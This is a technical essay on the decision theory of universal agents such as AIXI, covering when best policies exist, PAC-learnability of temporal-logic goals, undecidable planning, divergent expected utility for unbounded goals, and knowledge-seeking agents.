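With finitely many actions and percepts, continuity also gives a single horizon for all histories. For every margin ε there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for H steps have utilities within ε of each other. Yang and colleagues take this from the Heine–Cantor theorem, a standard result in analysis, but we can also argue for it directly. Suppose that for some ε no horizon works. Call an opening segment unsettled if two of its continuations differ in utility by more than ε. Then there are unsettled segments of every length, and every beginning of an unsettled segment is itself unsettled. The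 empty segment therefore has infinitely many unsettled extensions. Only finitely many next steps are possible, so at least one leads to a segment that also has infinitely many. Repeating this from each new segment gives an endless history whose opening segments are all unsettled, so u is not continuous there.

It follows that a continuous utility function is bounded. Take the horizon H for ε = 1 and pick one history that begins with each of the finitely many segments of length H. Every utility is then within 1 of the utility of one of these histories. The result would fail if a percept could be any whole number, because "utility equals the first percept" would then be continuous but have no upper limit.

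If u is computable, so is the horizon. Yang and colleagues run the program for u to accuracy ε on every segment of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. If the program needs input beyond the end of any segment, they move on to the next length. This search ends by the argument about unsettled segments, applied here to segments on which the program needs more input.

### A button that pays more for waiting

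Wyeth and Hutter give a simple goal with no best policy. The agent has a button, and only the first press counts. If the agent first presses it at step t, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/t, without discounting. If it never presses, it gets 0. The reward is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10, for example. Pressing one step later always gives a higher reward, so the reward can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. Choosing the step at random does not help, because pressing one step after the chosen one would raise the expected reward.

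This utility function is bounded, and it is continuous everywhere except at the history in which the agent never presses. However long the agent has waited, it can still get a utility near 1, but it gets 0 if it waits forever. If never pressing had utility 1, the function would be continuous and the best policy would be never to press. A discount factor of 0.9 also makes the function continuous, but the best policy is then to press at step 4. With full weight on step 1, a first press is worth 0.540 at step 3, 0.547 at step 4 and 0.525 at step 5.

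Whenever utility is bounded, continuous or not, the achievable values have a least upper bound, and some policy comes within any given margin of it. For a margin of 0.01, the agent can wait until step 100 and press. But without a best policy, the agent can't be defined as the one that follows it. Someone has to choose a margin, and a smaller one would always earn more.

The agent must also be designed to accept the margin. Suppose an agent rates each action by the least upper bound of what it could still earn afterwards. At step t, it rates pressing at 1 − 1/t and waiting at 1, so it waits at every step and earns 0.

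### Why every continuous goal has a best policy

Wyeth and Hutter state that a best policy exists for continuous utility functions, citing the compactness of the space of histories and a similar 2014 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. The argument needs to consider only deterministic policies, because a randomised policy is an average of deterministic ones and cannot beat all of them.

1. List all finite histories as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. A policy chooses one action for each.
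2. Let V\* be the least upper bound of the expected utilities that policies can achieve. It is finite because u is bounded. Take a sequence of policies whose values converge to V\*.
3. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies take the same action after h₁. Keep those and drop the rest. Of the ones left, infinitely many take the same action after h₂. Keep those, and continue down the list. The shared actions make up a new policy, π\*.
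4. Pick any ε and let H be its horizon. Only finitely many histories are shorter than H, so policies arbitrarily late in the sequence agree with π\* on all of them. Such a policy gives the first H steps the same probabilities as π\* does, and later steps change the utility by at most ε. The value of π\* is therefore at least V\* − ε.
5. This holds for every ε, so the value of π\* is V\*.

The button example shows where the argument fails without continuity. The policies "press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on have values that rise towards 1. For any number of steps, all but finitely many of these policies wait at least that long, so step 3 of the argument produces the policy that never presses. Its value is 0, because there is no horizon beyond which later actions have little effect on value.

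The proof works for any beliefs, including the universal mixture. For interactions that can end, Wyeth and Hutter extend the continuity condition to finite histories. The extended condition rules out some natural goals, such as one that subtracts a fixed penalty of 1 if the interaction ever ends. A finite history incurs the full penalty however long it matches an endless history, which incurs none, so the utility is discontinuous. A penalty that shrinks towards zero the later the interaction ends would be allowed.

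The proof gives no method for finding π\*. Step 3 requires knowing which action infinitely many policies share, and no finite amount of checking reveals that.

### Goals that jump but still have a best policy

Continuity is sufficient for a best policy but not necessary. Suppose the utility u is 1 if the agent presses a button infinitely often and 0 otherwise. This function is discontinuous at every history, because any opening segment can be followed by endless pressing or by no more presses. But if the interaction never ends, an agent that presses at every step gets utility 1 in every environment, and a one-line program can implement this policy.

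"Press infinitely often" is a tail event, meaning that changing any finite part of the history makes no difference to whether it happens. Wyeth and Hutter warn that optimal policies for tail events are "commonly undefined" and cite the delayed button. That goal is not strictly a tail event, since it depends on when the first press occurs, but a modified version is one and supports their warning. Let the first press, at step t, turn a lamp on forever with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise leave it dark forever. The goal "the lamp is on infinitely often" is a tail event, and it has no best policy, because a later first press always has a better chance of working but never pressing leaves the lamp dark. "Press infinitely often" does have a best policy because the agent completely controls its own presses.

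The existence proof works even for a discontinuous utility, as long as the utility only jumps up in the limit, never down. Take the goal "the red lamp never lights" in an environment that never ends. The policies in the proof's sequence keep the lamp dark forever with probabilities that converge to V\*. For any n, some late policy in the sequence agrees with π\* for the first n steps, so π\* keeps the lamp dark that long with probability at least V\*. Since this holds for every n, π\* keeps the lamp dark forever with probability at least V\*.

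For a goal of the form "make this happen eventually", utility stays the same however long the event is delayed, but drops if the event never happens. In the environment just described, "the lamp comes on at some point" has no best policy, even though its utility can only be 0 or 1. These examples assume the agent knows its environment. The universal mixture also contains environments that punish delay, so they do not settle whether AIXI would lack a best policy for such a goal.

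### Learning goals stated in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for goals like these. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 to specify how computer systems should behave. A formula combines statements about the current step using "and", "or", "not" and four operators for time. X a means that a holds at the next step, G a that it holds at every step, and F a that it holds at some step. The formula a U b means that b holds at some step and a holds at every step until then. Standard control problems have short formulas. Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart is "G up", and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is "F G up". The utility is 1 if the history satisfies the formula and 0 if not, so expected utility is the probability of satisfying it.

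Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which of these goals an agent can learn from experience. Their environments are far simpler than AIXI's. They have finitely many states, the agent always sees the current state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent may also restart whenever it likes. Every LTL goal has a best policy in such an environment, so the remaining question is whether the agent can find a good one.

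The usual standard is PAC, or "probably approximately correct". The user names a margin ε and a failure probability δ. In every environment, the algorithm must return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of moves it observes first may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is learnable by this standard if and only if, for some fixed n, the first n steps of any history determine whether it satisfies the goal. For utilities of 0 and 1 this is the same as continuity, since two histories that agree up to the horizon for a margin of 1/2 must have the same utility. In the table, a is a statement about what the agent observes, and the column on best policies covers all environments that never end, including those with infinitely many states.

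| Formula | Meaning | What a finite history can settle | Always a best policy? | PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and X a | a holds for two steps | "Yes" or "no" | Yes | Yes |
| G a | a always holds | Only "no" | Yes | No |
| F a | a holds eventually | Only "yes" | No | No |
| G F a | a holds infinitely often | Neither | No | No |
| F G a | a holds from some step on | Neither | No | No |

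The proof of the negative half uses two environments with the states start, good and bad. In the first environment, action 1 leads from start to good with probability p, and action 2 leads from start to bad with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays at start. The second environment swaps the two actions. The agent can't leave good or bad, and its goal is to reach good eventually. An agent that always chooses the correct action succeeds with probability 1, however small p is.

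Now take any policy. Whichever action takes the agent out of start, it leads to good in one environment and to bad in the other, so the policy's success probabilities in the two add up to 1. No policy can be within 0.1 of the best in both. Until the agent sees a move out of start, the environments look identical, and in at least one of them its choice is wrong at least half the time. The chance of seeing no such move in N samples is at least (1 − p) to the power N. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the agent therefore needs

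$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 samples when p is 0.1, 1,609 when p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. The agent does not know p, so no number of samples is enough for every value of p.

Discounting removes the problem by giving slow success almost no value. If reaching good gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, then at p = 0.001 even the correct action has a value below 0.01, so an agent with a margin of 0.01 can guess wrong and still be within it.

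Yang and colleagues cover every other infinite-horizon formula by choosing which statements hold in which states, so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching the good state. For "a holds infinitely often", a can hold in the good state and never in the bad one. They show that every formula without a fixed horizon allows such a construction, sometimes with loops of several states. For formulas with a fixed horizon, they build a small machine that tracks the formula alongside the environment and gives a reward of 1 if the history satisfies it. An existing algorithm for finite-horizon reward then gives the guarantee.

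Yang and colleagues also tested fifteen existing algorithms, made by combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. In the environment with the states start, good and bad, they tried five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they estimated how often the algorithm returned a policy within 0.1 of the best. At each p, the success rate climbed from 0 to 1 as the sample grew, but the sample needed to reach 90 per cent rose steeply as p fell. A second test, on a grid with traps where moves failed with probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, gave similar results with up to 150,000 samples. They call the growth exponential. The lower bound grows only like 1/p, but this also looks exponential when each value of p is a fixed fraction of the one before, as it is here. The experiments illustrate the theorem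 but add little, since the theorem covers every possible algorithm.

In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues prove the positive counterpart, that every computable utility function is PAC-learnable, whether or not it comes from a formula. They compute the horizon H for a margin of ε/2, treat each history of up to H steps as a separate state, and give the approximate utility as the reward at step H. The result is again a finite-horizon reward problem, but a very large one. With ten states, two actions and a horizon of 44, there are more than 10⁵⁷ histories of full length. The 2023 definition of PAC-learnable drops the 2021 requirement that the number of samples grow only polynomially. Goals without a horizon are still not PAC-learnable, because they need unboundedly many samples as p shrinks.

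Computability is not necessary for learning, either. Yang and colleagues describe a goal that gives 0 to the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep growing, and 1 to every other sequence. The goal is discontinuous at that sequence, so it is not computable. But in an environment with finitely many states, a policy without memory has no chance of producing the sequence, so every such policy is optimal and there is nothing to learn.

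A practical way round the negative theorem is to change the goal slightly. In 2017, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL, in which each "always" or "eventually" expires with a fixed probability at every step. Yang and colleagues prove that these goals are computable and therefore learnable. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.1 per step, the horizon for a margin of 0.01 is 44 steps, just as for discounted reward. But an agent with this goal prefers a 1 per cent chance of success now to certain success at step 50, because the probability that the goal has not expired by then is only about 0.5 per cent.

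Later work mostly keeps the original goals and changes the guarantee or the information available. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates these goals into long-run average reward while preserving optimal policies. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) works with regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for optimality in the limit, with no deadline for reaching it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) keeps the PAC standard but uses the expected conditional distance, roughly the average number of steps in a successful attempt. In the pair of environments above, this distance is 1/p, which is the information the agent lacked.

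For a universal agent, the lack of a PAC guarantee is the least damaging of the three failures. A PAC guarantee must hold in every environment, whereas a Bayesian agent maximises an average under its own beliefs. At start, such an agent would put some weight on each value of p and each assignment of the actions, and could compare policies without a PAC guarantee. AIXI with ordinary reward has no PAC guarantee either, since it cannot restart and may fall into a trap before it has learned where the traps are.

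### Planning when the environment is known

Even an agent that knows its environment exactly may face a problem that no algorithm solves. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment has finitely many states but the agent sees only signs of the current one. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that when the future is endless, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP and every threshold whether some policy does better than the threshold. Their proof covers total reward, average reward and the goal of avoiding certain states.

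Proofs of this kind turn the halting problem into a planning problem. In a construction from *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), the agent plays letters one by one and tries to reach a target. If a machine C halts, the agent can spell out a record of C's halting run, and repeating the record pushes the chance of reaching the target above a given threshold. The reduction also requires that no policy passes the threshold if C runs forever. An algorithm that decides whether some policy passes the threshold would then also decide whether C halts.

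Undecidability here depends on both the endless future and the agent's partial view. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* studies environments described compactly, by rules for what each action requires and what it changes. In these environments, the average-reward question is undecidable when the agent has only a partial view and its policy is unrestricted. The paper shows that the remaining cases are decidable, placing them in the classes EXP and NEXP (deterministic and nondeterministic exponential time). *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) notes that a finite horizon makes the question decidable even for an agent that sees nothing, although the question is still NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

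Madani and colleagues prove that the threshold question stays undecidable even with discounted reward. Searching a finite tree approximates the best discounted value, as with AIμ, but cannot confirm that this value exactly equals the threshold. Discounting does help when an approximate answer is enough. Madani and colleagues show that without discounting, even approximation is undecidable. For the goal of reaching a target, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) states that no algorithm can distinguish POMDPs where the best chance of success is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3.

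A program can still compute, in the limit, the best achievable chance of meeting such a goal. It tries longer and longer plans, computes each plan's chance of reaching the target by its last step, and keeps the highest value found so far. This value converges to the best achievable chance from below, so that chance is lower semicomputable, like Solomonoff's M.

Avoiding a state forever is the clearest example of a goal that has a best policy but no general algorithm for solving it. When a sequence of policies converges, the limit policy's probability of avoiding the state can be higher than the limit of the sequence's probabilities, but never lower. Every POMDP therefore has a policy that maximizes the probability of avoiding the state. But no algorithm can decide in general whether that maximum probability exceeds a given threshold.

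## What goes wrong when the goal has no upper limit?

In the delayed-button examples, utility lay between 0 and 1. The agent had no best policy, but it could pick one within a chosen margin of the best achievable value. If utility has no upper limit, even that can be impossible. In the St. Petersburg game, the classic example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the agent gets 2ⁿ paperclips if that happens on toss n. Each n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and so adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips, which is therefore infinite.

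An ordinary agent may never be offered such a game, but a universal agent's beliefs already include similar gambles. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* for an agent that submits one number to an unknown function and cares about the number it returns. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the proof to an agent that acts and observes forever.

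### Computably unbounded goals

In the 2009 version, utility depends on the infinite sequence of percepts. De Blanc's condition is that the utility function is computably unbounded from above. This means there is a program that takes a finite string of percepts and, if it halts, prints a lower bound on the utility of every continuation of that string. For any number, some string makes the program print a larger one. The program need not halt on every string, and its lower bounds need not be close to the true utility.

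For example, suppose there are three percepts, "clip", "blank" and "audit". Utility is the number of clips before the first audit, or 0 if no audit ever comes. A program can count the clips as soon as it reads an audit, and there is no highest possible count.

This example also shows that the theorem can apply when there are only finitely many percepts, as in AIXI. Every continuous utility function is then bounded, so an unbounded one must be discontinuous somewhere. The one in this example is discontinuous at every history without an audit. Such a history has utility 0, but after any finite part of it, a million more clips and then an audit could still follow. No program can give a finite upper bound on utility before the audit, so the goal is not computable in the earlier sense. It is still computably unbounded, which is all de Blanc's proof requires. If percepts can be any whole number,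 as de Blanc allows, even a computable goal can meet this condition.

### Why the expectation diverges

De Blanc's theorem states that if a goal is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. This happens because short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose an n-bit program has weight 2⁻ⁿ and can deliver 2^(2ⁿ) clips before the audit. Multiplying the clips by the weight gives 2^(2ⁿ − n), which grows without limit as n increases.

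| Program length | Weight | Clips delivered | Weight × clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 2³², about 4.3 billion | about 134 million |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits | a number with 306 digits |

Real programs also need some fixed instructions, but these only delay the effect. If they take 1,000 bits, a program with 5 further bits contributes almost nothing (2⁻⁹⁷³), while one with 10 further bits contributes 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

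A steeper prior could cancel this particular family of programs, so the proof uses a sequence that no computable penalty can cancel.

1. List all programs that print a number, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which record how much the small Turing machines that eventually halt can do.
2. B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. Otherwise, adding a constant to f would give a computable function F that is never below B. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own position m in the list, so one of the programs prints F(m) + 1. Then B(m) is at least F(m) + 1, which is a contradiction.
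3. Turn each of these programs into an environment. The environment repeats the percepts seen so far, runs the program to get a number N, and searches for further percepts that guarantee a utility of at least N. It shows the agent those percepts, followed by a fixed percept forever, and ignores the agent's actions.
4. This conversion is mechanical, and de Blanc assumes a computable lower bound on each environment's prior weight. The weights of the converted environments therefore shrink no faster than some computable rate.
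5. B outgrows the reciprocal of that rate infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility of at least one divided by their weight, and each adds at least 1 to the expectation.

More evidence doesn't help, because each of these environments assigned probability 1 to every percept so far. Bayes' rule can therefore only have raised its weight.

In the audit example, utility is never negative, so every policy has infinite expected utility. A policy that makes clips ties with one that does nothing, and allowing a margin of error doesn't help because there is no finite value to approximate. If a goal is also computably unbounded from below, as when the agent can lose clips without limit, de Blanc's argument also gives infinitely many terms of −1 or less, so the expectation is undefined.

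Subtracting two policies' utilities within each environment before adding up doesn't solve the problem. If the policies begin with different actions, the sum of the differences is also undefined. Environments that ignore the agent's actions cancel out, but others deliver the huge number of clips only after a particular first action and otherwise hold an audit at once. After weighting, infinitely many of these environments put the first policy ahead by at least 1, and infinitely many put the second ahead by at least 1.

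### How much depends on the assumptions?

De Blanc assumes that the agent gives positive weight to every computable environment and that a program can compute a lower bound on the weight from the environment's description. AIXI's usual weights meet both conditions. The weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the environment's shortest description, is not computable, but any known description gives a lower bound on it.

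One participant in the online discussion *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* thinks the result is easy to oversell. The lower bound must be computable even for a program that may never produce a valid environment. The participant sees the divergence as an artefact of this odd requirement. Without it, the weight could depend on how much utility the program eventually produces.

This objection has some force for de Blanc's environments, which are deterministic, but little for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter's class also includes random environments, which allow a shorter proof. A comment on the essay *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* describes an environment that picks a target utility at random and searches for an outcome at least that good. If it picks each target 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, this is the St. Petersburg game. The expectation under this single environment is infinite,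 so giving it any positive weight makes the agent's overall expectation infinite. The environment can play the game after any finite history by reproducing that history first.

The other assumption is that utility depends only on percepts. De Blanc suggests that this may be the most philosophically questionable part of the argument, since people care about their families, not just their perceptions of them. He notes that the theorem does not cover other utility functions, whose expected values might or might not be finite.

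The draft *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* argues that some goals about the world fail in the same way. It considers a program that contains all past observations in C bits and then creates f(m) happy lives. Specifying m takes about log₂ m more bits, so the program's weight is about 2⁻ᶜ/m, while f(m) can grow far faster than m. The argument assumes that the universe is a program and that only part of the computation counts as real, which the draft calls a strange metaphysical claim.

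### Kolmogorov complexity as a goal

De Blanc believes the problem does not arise for an agent whose utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of its percept sequence, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints that sequence. He writes that this utility is unbounded but has a finite expectation under any policy.

His theorem does not apply to this goal, because no program can certify arbitrarily high complexity. If one could, a second program, far shorter than a million bits, could search for a sequence with a certified complexity above a million bits and print it, which would contradict the certificate. The goal can still have an infinite expectation, depending on the prior.

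De Blanc's example prior gives the i-th program in a list a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. Writing down i takes about log₂ i bits, or at most about twice that if the description must also mark its own end. If the agent follows a computable policy, the complexity of its percepts is therefore at most 2 log₂ i plus a constant. The sum of 2⁻ⁱ log₂ i over all i is about 0.73, so the expected complexity is finite, as de Blanc claims. But the weights fall extremely fast. A 10-bit program is roughly the thousandth in the list, so it gets a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, instead of the 2⁻¹⁰ it would get if weighted by its length.

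Under the usual weights, the claim is false. For finite strings s, the corresponding sum is

$$\sum_s K(s)\,2^{-K(s)}$$

where K(s) is the complexity of s. This is the Shannon entropy, or average information content, of the universal distribution that gives s the weight 2 to the power −K(s). Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that the sum is infinite. Suppose instead that it equalled some finite number d. Dividing each term by d would give weights K(s)2⁻ᴷ⁽ˢ⁾/d that add up to 1, and, apart from finitely many short strings that we can leave out, a program could approximate them from below. The universal distribution is at least a fixed fraction 1/c of any such assignment. K(s) would therefore be at most cd for all the remaining strings, but complexity has no upper limit. Tadaki shows that the sum still diverges if we replace the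 factor K(s) by a much slower-growing function such as its logarithm, rounded down.

Tadaki's theorem concerns finite strings, but we can extend it to infinite percept sequences. For each string s, there is an environment that prints s in a code that marks where s ends, then prints zeros forever, whatever the agent does. The complexities of s, the environment and the percept sequence differ by at most a constant, so these environments alone make the expectation infinite.

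De Blanc's remark is therefore true for computable policies if the prior covers only deterministic computable environments and the average length of their shortest programs is finite. Weights of 4⁻ᴷ make this average finite. At most 2ⁿ environments have complexity n, so the average is at most a constant times the sum of n/2ⁿ over all n, which is 2. The remark is false for weights of 2⁻ᴷ. It is also false for any prior that, like AIXI's, gives positive weight to an environment whose percepts are fair coin flips, because with probability one no finite program prints an endless sequence of coin flips.

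Even where the remark is true, the goal has no best computable policy. One possible environment repeats the agent's actions as percepts. Computable policies can make these percepts arbitrarily complex by starting with longer incompressible strings of actions. Since the environment has a fixed positive weight, the expected utility has no upper limit either.

### What would it take to repair the goal?

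One response is to keep the goal of "as many paperclips as possible" but rank gambles by something other than expected utility. The essay *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* shows a drawback of this. Consider a lottery that gives 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on paperclips, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Suppose that for each prize, the agent would rather have a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up than the prize itself. This seems reasonable if it wants as many paperclips as possible, since half of 3 is more than 1 and half of 9 is more than 3.

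If every prize in the lottery is replaced by the coin flip the agent prefers to it, the chance of getting nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which is still 1/2. The chance of getting 1 is still 1/4, and all the other chances are unchanged. Every part has improved, but the lottery is the same as before. The agent must therefore either give up the principle that improving every part improves the whole, or refuse to compare some lotteries. Several commenters prefer to exclude lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. A universal agent can't do this without changing its beliefs, because its mixture is already such a lottery.

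De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest repair. For example, n clips could have utility n/(n + 1,000), where 1,000 is an arbitrary choice, and an endless supply could have utility 1. This keeps the original ranking of guaranteed outcomes but not the ranking of gambles. An agent that maximises the expected number of clips prefers a 1 per cent chance of a billion clips to a guaranteed million. The bounded agent prefers the guaranteed million, which it values at 0.999, to the gamble, which it values at less than 0.01.

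Bounding the utility function guarantees that expected utility is finite, but not that a best policy exists. If a factory can run only once and makes t clips when the agent starts it at step t, an agent with bounded utility still faces the delayed-button problem.

Discounting gives a best policy if the number of clips per step has an upper limit, as rewards do in standard definitions of AIXI such as the one in *Quantum AIXI* (2025). Without this limit, discounting does not help, because an environment can report an enormous number of clips in its first percept.

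Discounting changes the goal more than bounding does. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the agent prefers one clip now to one clip at every step forever, starting 22 steps later. With a factor closer to 1, the delay must be longer to produce this preference, but a long enough delay still does. Genewein and colleagues list a fixed horizon as the alternative to discounting in AIXI's assumptions. A fixed horizon counts all clips equally up to a deadline and ignores any made later. "As many paperclips as possible in the first million steps" is therefore bounded if each step can add at most one clip.

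We can also keep the goal and restrict the hypotheses. The proposed counterexample in *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* does this unintentionally. Its i-th environment has probability 3/4ⁱ and gives at most 2ⁱ units of utility, so the expected utility is at most 3. It fails as a counterexample because the theorem requires the hypotheses to include every computable environment that fits the data, including those whose payoffs grow much faster. The restriction does keep expected utility finite, but the agent is no longer universal. If the true environment is excluded, no evidence can give it positive probability. A commenter on the impossibility essay suggests that physics may allow only finitely many outcomes. This would solve the problem only if the agent gave zero probability to every theory that allows infinitely many.

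The last option, often called a leverage penalty, is to penalize hypotheses with huge stakes. A participant in the counterexample discussion suggests dividing a weight such as 2⁻ⁿ by the utility that hypothesis n produces. The product of weight and utility is then at most 2⁻ⁿ for each hypothesis, so the sum converges. The agent keeps its goal and can still give every deterministic computable environment some weight. It would still have to exclude random environments with infinite expected utility, such as the St. Petersburg game, because no positive weight makes their contribution finite.

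The penalty is mild for ordinary stakes. Dividing an environment's weight by a billion is equivalent to lengthening its description by 30 bits, which adds about 41 to the maximum number of mistakes in Solomonoff's bound. For numbers like those in de Blanc's proof, an agent would need more extra evidence than it could gather in practice. The penalised weights also have no computable lower bound, because computing a hypothesis's utility may never finish.

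In the comments on the impossibility essay, one participant accepts that a particular decision is unlikely to affect an astronomical number of people but sees no reason to think a very large universe is unlikely. A penalty on the total number of paperclips would lower the probability of a universe full of them even if the agent could influence almost none of them. The penalty also makes the agent's beliefs depend on its utility function, so changing the goal from paperclips to staples would require changing the prior too. This matters for orthogonality arguments that hold the agent's beliefs fixed.

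## Does replacing reward with another goal make the agent harder to compute?

When the goal is discounted reward with recursive values, AIXI has ε-optimal policies that are limit computable (Δ⁰₂) and an optimal policy that is Δ⁰₃. Suppose we replace reward with another goal but keep the universal mixture and the planning rule. To show that this makes the agent harder to compute, we need a lower bound for the new goal that rules out the levels known to be enough for reward. A higher upper bound would not show this, because someone may later find a better method.

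### Agents that seek knowledge

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward. Leike and Hutter study two kinds, each with a lifetime that ends at some step m. The entropy-seeking agent wants its percepts to surprise it. A series of percepts with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a fair coin flip carries 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries 10. After a history h, the value of a policy π is the expected surprise of everything the agent will perceive up to step m:

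$$V_H^{\pi}(h)=\sum_{e_t\ldots e_m}-\,\xi_{\text{norm}}(e_t\ldots e_m\mid h,\,a_t\ldots a_m)\,\log_2\xi_{\text{norm}}(e_t\ldots e_m\mid h,\,a_t\ldots a_m)$$

Here π chooses the actions, and ξ_norm is the universal mixture rescaled at each step so that its probabilities add up to one.

The information-seeking agent wants its percepts to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Suppose environment ν has weight w(ν) now and w′(ν) after the percepts up to step m. The agent then gains

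$$\sum_{\nu}w'(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}$$

bits of information, and it maximises the expected gain. (Leike and Hutter's formula differs slightly in how it rescales the probabilities.) If the percepts eliminate every environment except one that had a weight of 1/4, the gain is 2 bits.

The two goals conflict when the environment is noisy. In the lamp example, the right button lights a red lamp in environment A, which has weight 2/3, and a green lamp in environment B, which has weight 1/3. Now suppose there is also a third button, which lights a blue lamp at random half the time in both environments. The first press of the right button has an expected surprise of 0.92 bits, all of which is information about the environment. Every press of the third button has an expected surprise of 1 bit but gives no information about the environment. With two presses, the entropy-seeking agent presses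 the third button twice and never learns which environment it is in, while the information-seeking agent presses the right button. Leike and Hutter also report that information-seeking agents learn to predict the results of actions they do not take, which AIXI generally does not.

Both goals can serve as utility functions in the sense that each assigns a number to a history, but that number depends on the agent's own beliefs. An agent with a different universal computer would find different histories surprising, so "seek surprise" describes a family of goals, one for each set of beliefs. No program can compute these utilities exactly, because they depend on ξ_norm, which is incomputable.

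Leike and Hutter rescale the mixture because the original probabilities can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. In their example, the agent gives equal weight to two environments and considers only the next percept. After action α, the first environment prints 0 and the second prints 1, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise they stop. After action β, both print 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise stop. Only α lets the agent tell the environments apart. Without rescaling, β scores 0.5 bits and α scores 0.43, because the missing probability makes a predictable percept look uncertain. With rescaling, α scores 1 bit and β scores 0.

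The rescaled agent chooses the more informative action. If missing probability means that the interaction ends, this action carries a 90 per cent risk of ending it. The agent cannot take that risk into account, because rescaling has removed endings from its beliefs.

### How much harder is knowledge-seeking?

With a finite lifetime, knowledge-seeking agents have the same upper bounds as reward-seeking agents. Leike and Hutter prove that both have limit computable ε-optimal policies and optimal policies at level Δ⁰₃. The rescaled probabilities are limit computable. Sums and products of limit computable quantities are also limit computable, as are logarithms of positive ones, so the values are limit computable. For both agents, choosing a best action adds a level because actions can tie exactly.

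When the future is endless and surprise or information is discounted like reward, the same method gives only Δ⁰₃ for ε-optimal policies and Δ⁰₄ for optimal policies, one level higher in each case. With reward, a program can combine the limits over running time and lookahead into one, because neither running longer nor looking further ahead can lower its estimate of the numerator in the value formula.

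An estimate of expected surprise can fall as the computation runs. A percept with probability p contributes −p log₂ p bits to the expected surprise, which is 0.5 bits when p is 0.25 but 0.14 bits when p is 0.9. As the computation finds more programs that print this percept, its estimate of p rises and the contribution may shrink. The value for each lifetime m is therefore only a limit of estimates that can rise or fall, and the value for an endless future is a limit of these limits.

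Discounting avoids this problem, however, if it gives each step's expected surprise its own weight. With 16 possible percepts, the expected surprise of one percept is at most 4 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the next 44 steps has less than 1 per cent of the weight, so it adds less than 0.04 bits to the weighted average. A machine with a halting oracle can compute the value of the first 44 steps to any accuracy, and it can make the remaining error as small as we like by looking further ahead. The discounted value is therefore limit computable, and so are ε-optimal policies.

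The same reasoning applies to information-seeking, because a percept's expected information never exceeds its expected surprise. With this form of discounting, the extra level comes from the proof method, not the goal.

There are no matching lower bounds either. Leike and Hutter leave open whether anyone can improve the Δ⁰₃ bound for the best knowledge-seeking policies, and they expect that no one can. Even if they are right, these agents would be no higher in the hierarchy than the upper bound for reward-maximizing agents.

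### What is a history worth if it stops?

Knowledge-seeking agents with rescaled beliefs can ignore the possibility that a history ends. Wyeth and Hutter use the original mixture without rescaling it, so if its missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, their general utility function must assign values to finite histories as well as infinite ones.

This reading makes the mathematics quite ordinary. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure over histories corresponds to exactly one probability measure P over finite and endless histories together. The probability P(h) that the history stops at h is the semimeasure loss there. The value of a policy is then a standard expected utility:

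$$V=\sum_{h\ \text{finite}}P(h)\,u(h)+\int_{\text{endless}}u\,dP$$

Recursive values already account for endings by counting no reward after them. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent using these values behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that brings certain death, provided that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the same agent takes an action that brings certain death whenever one is available.

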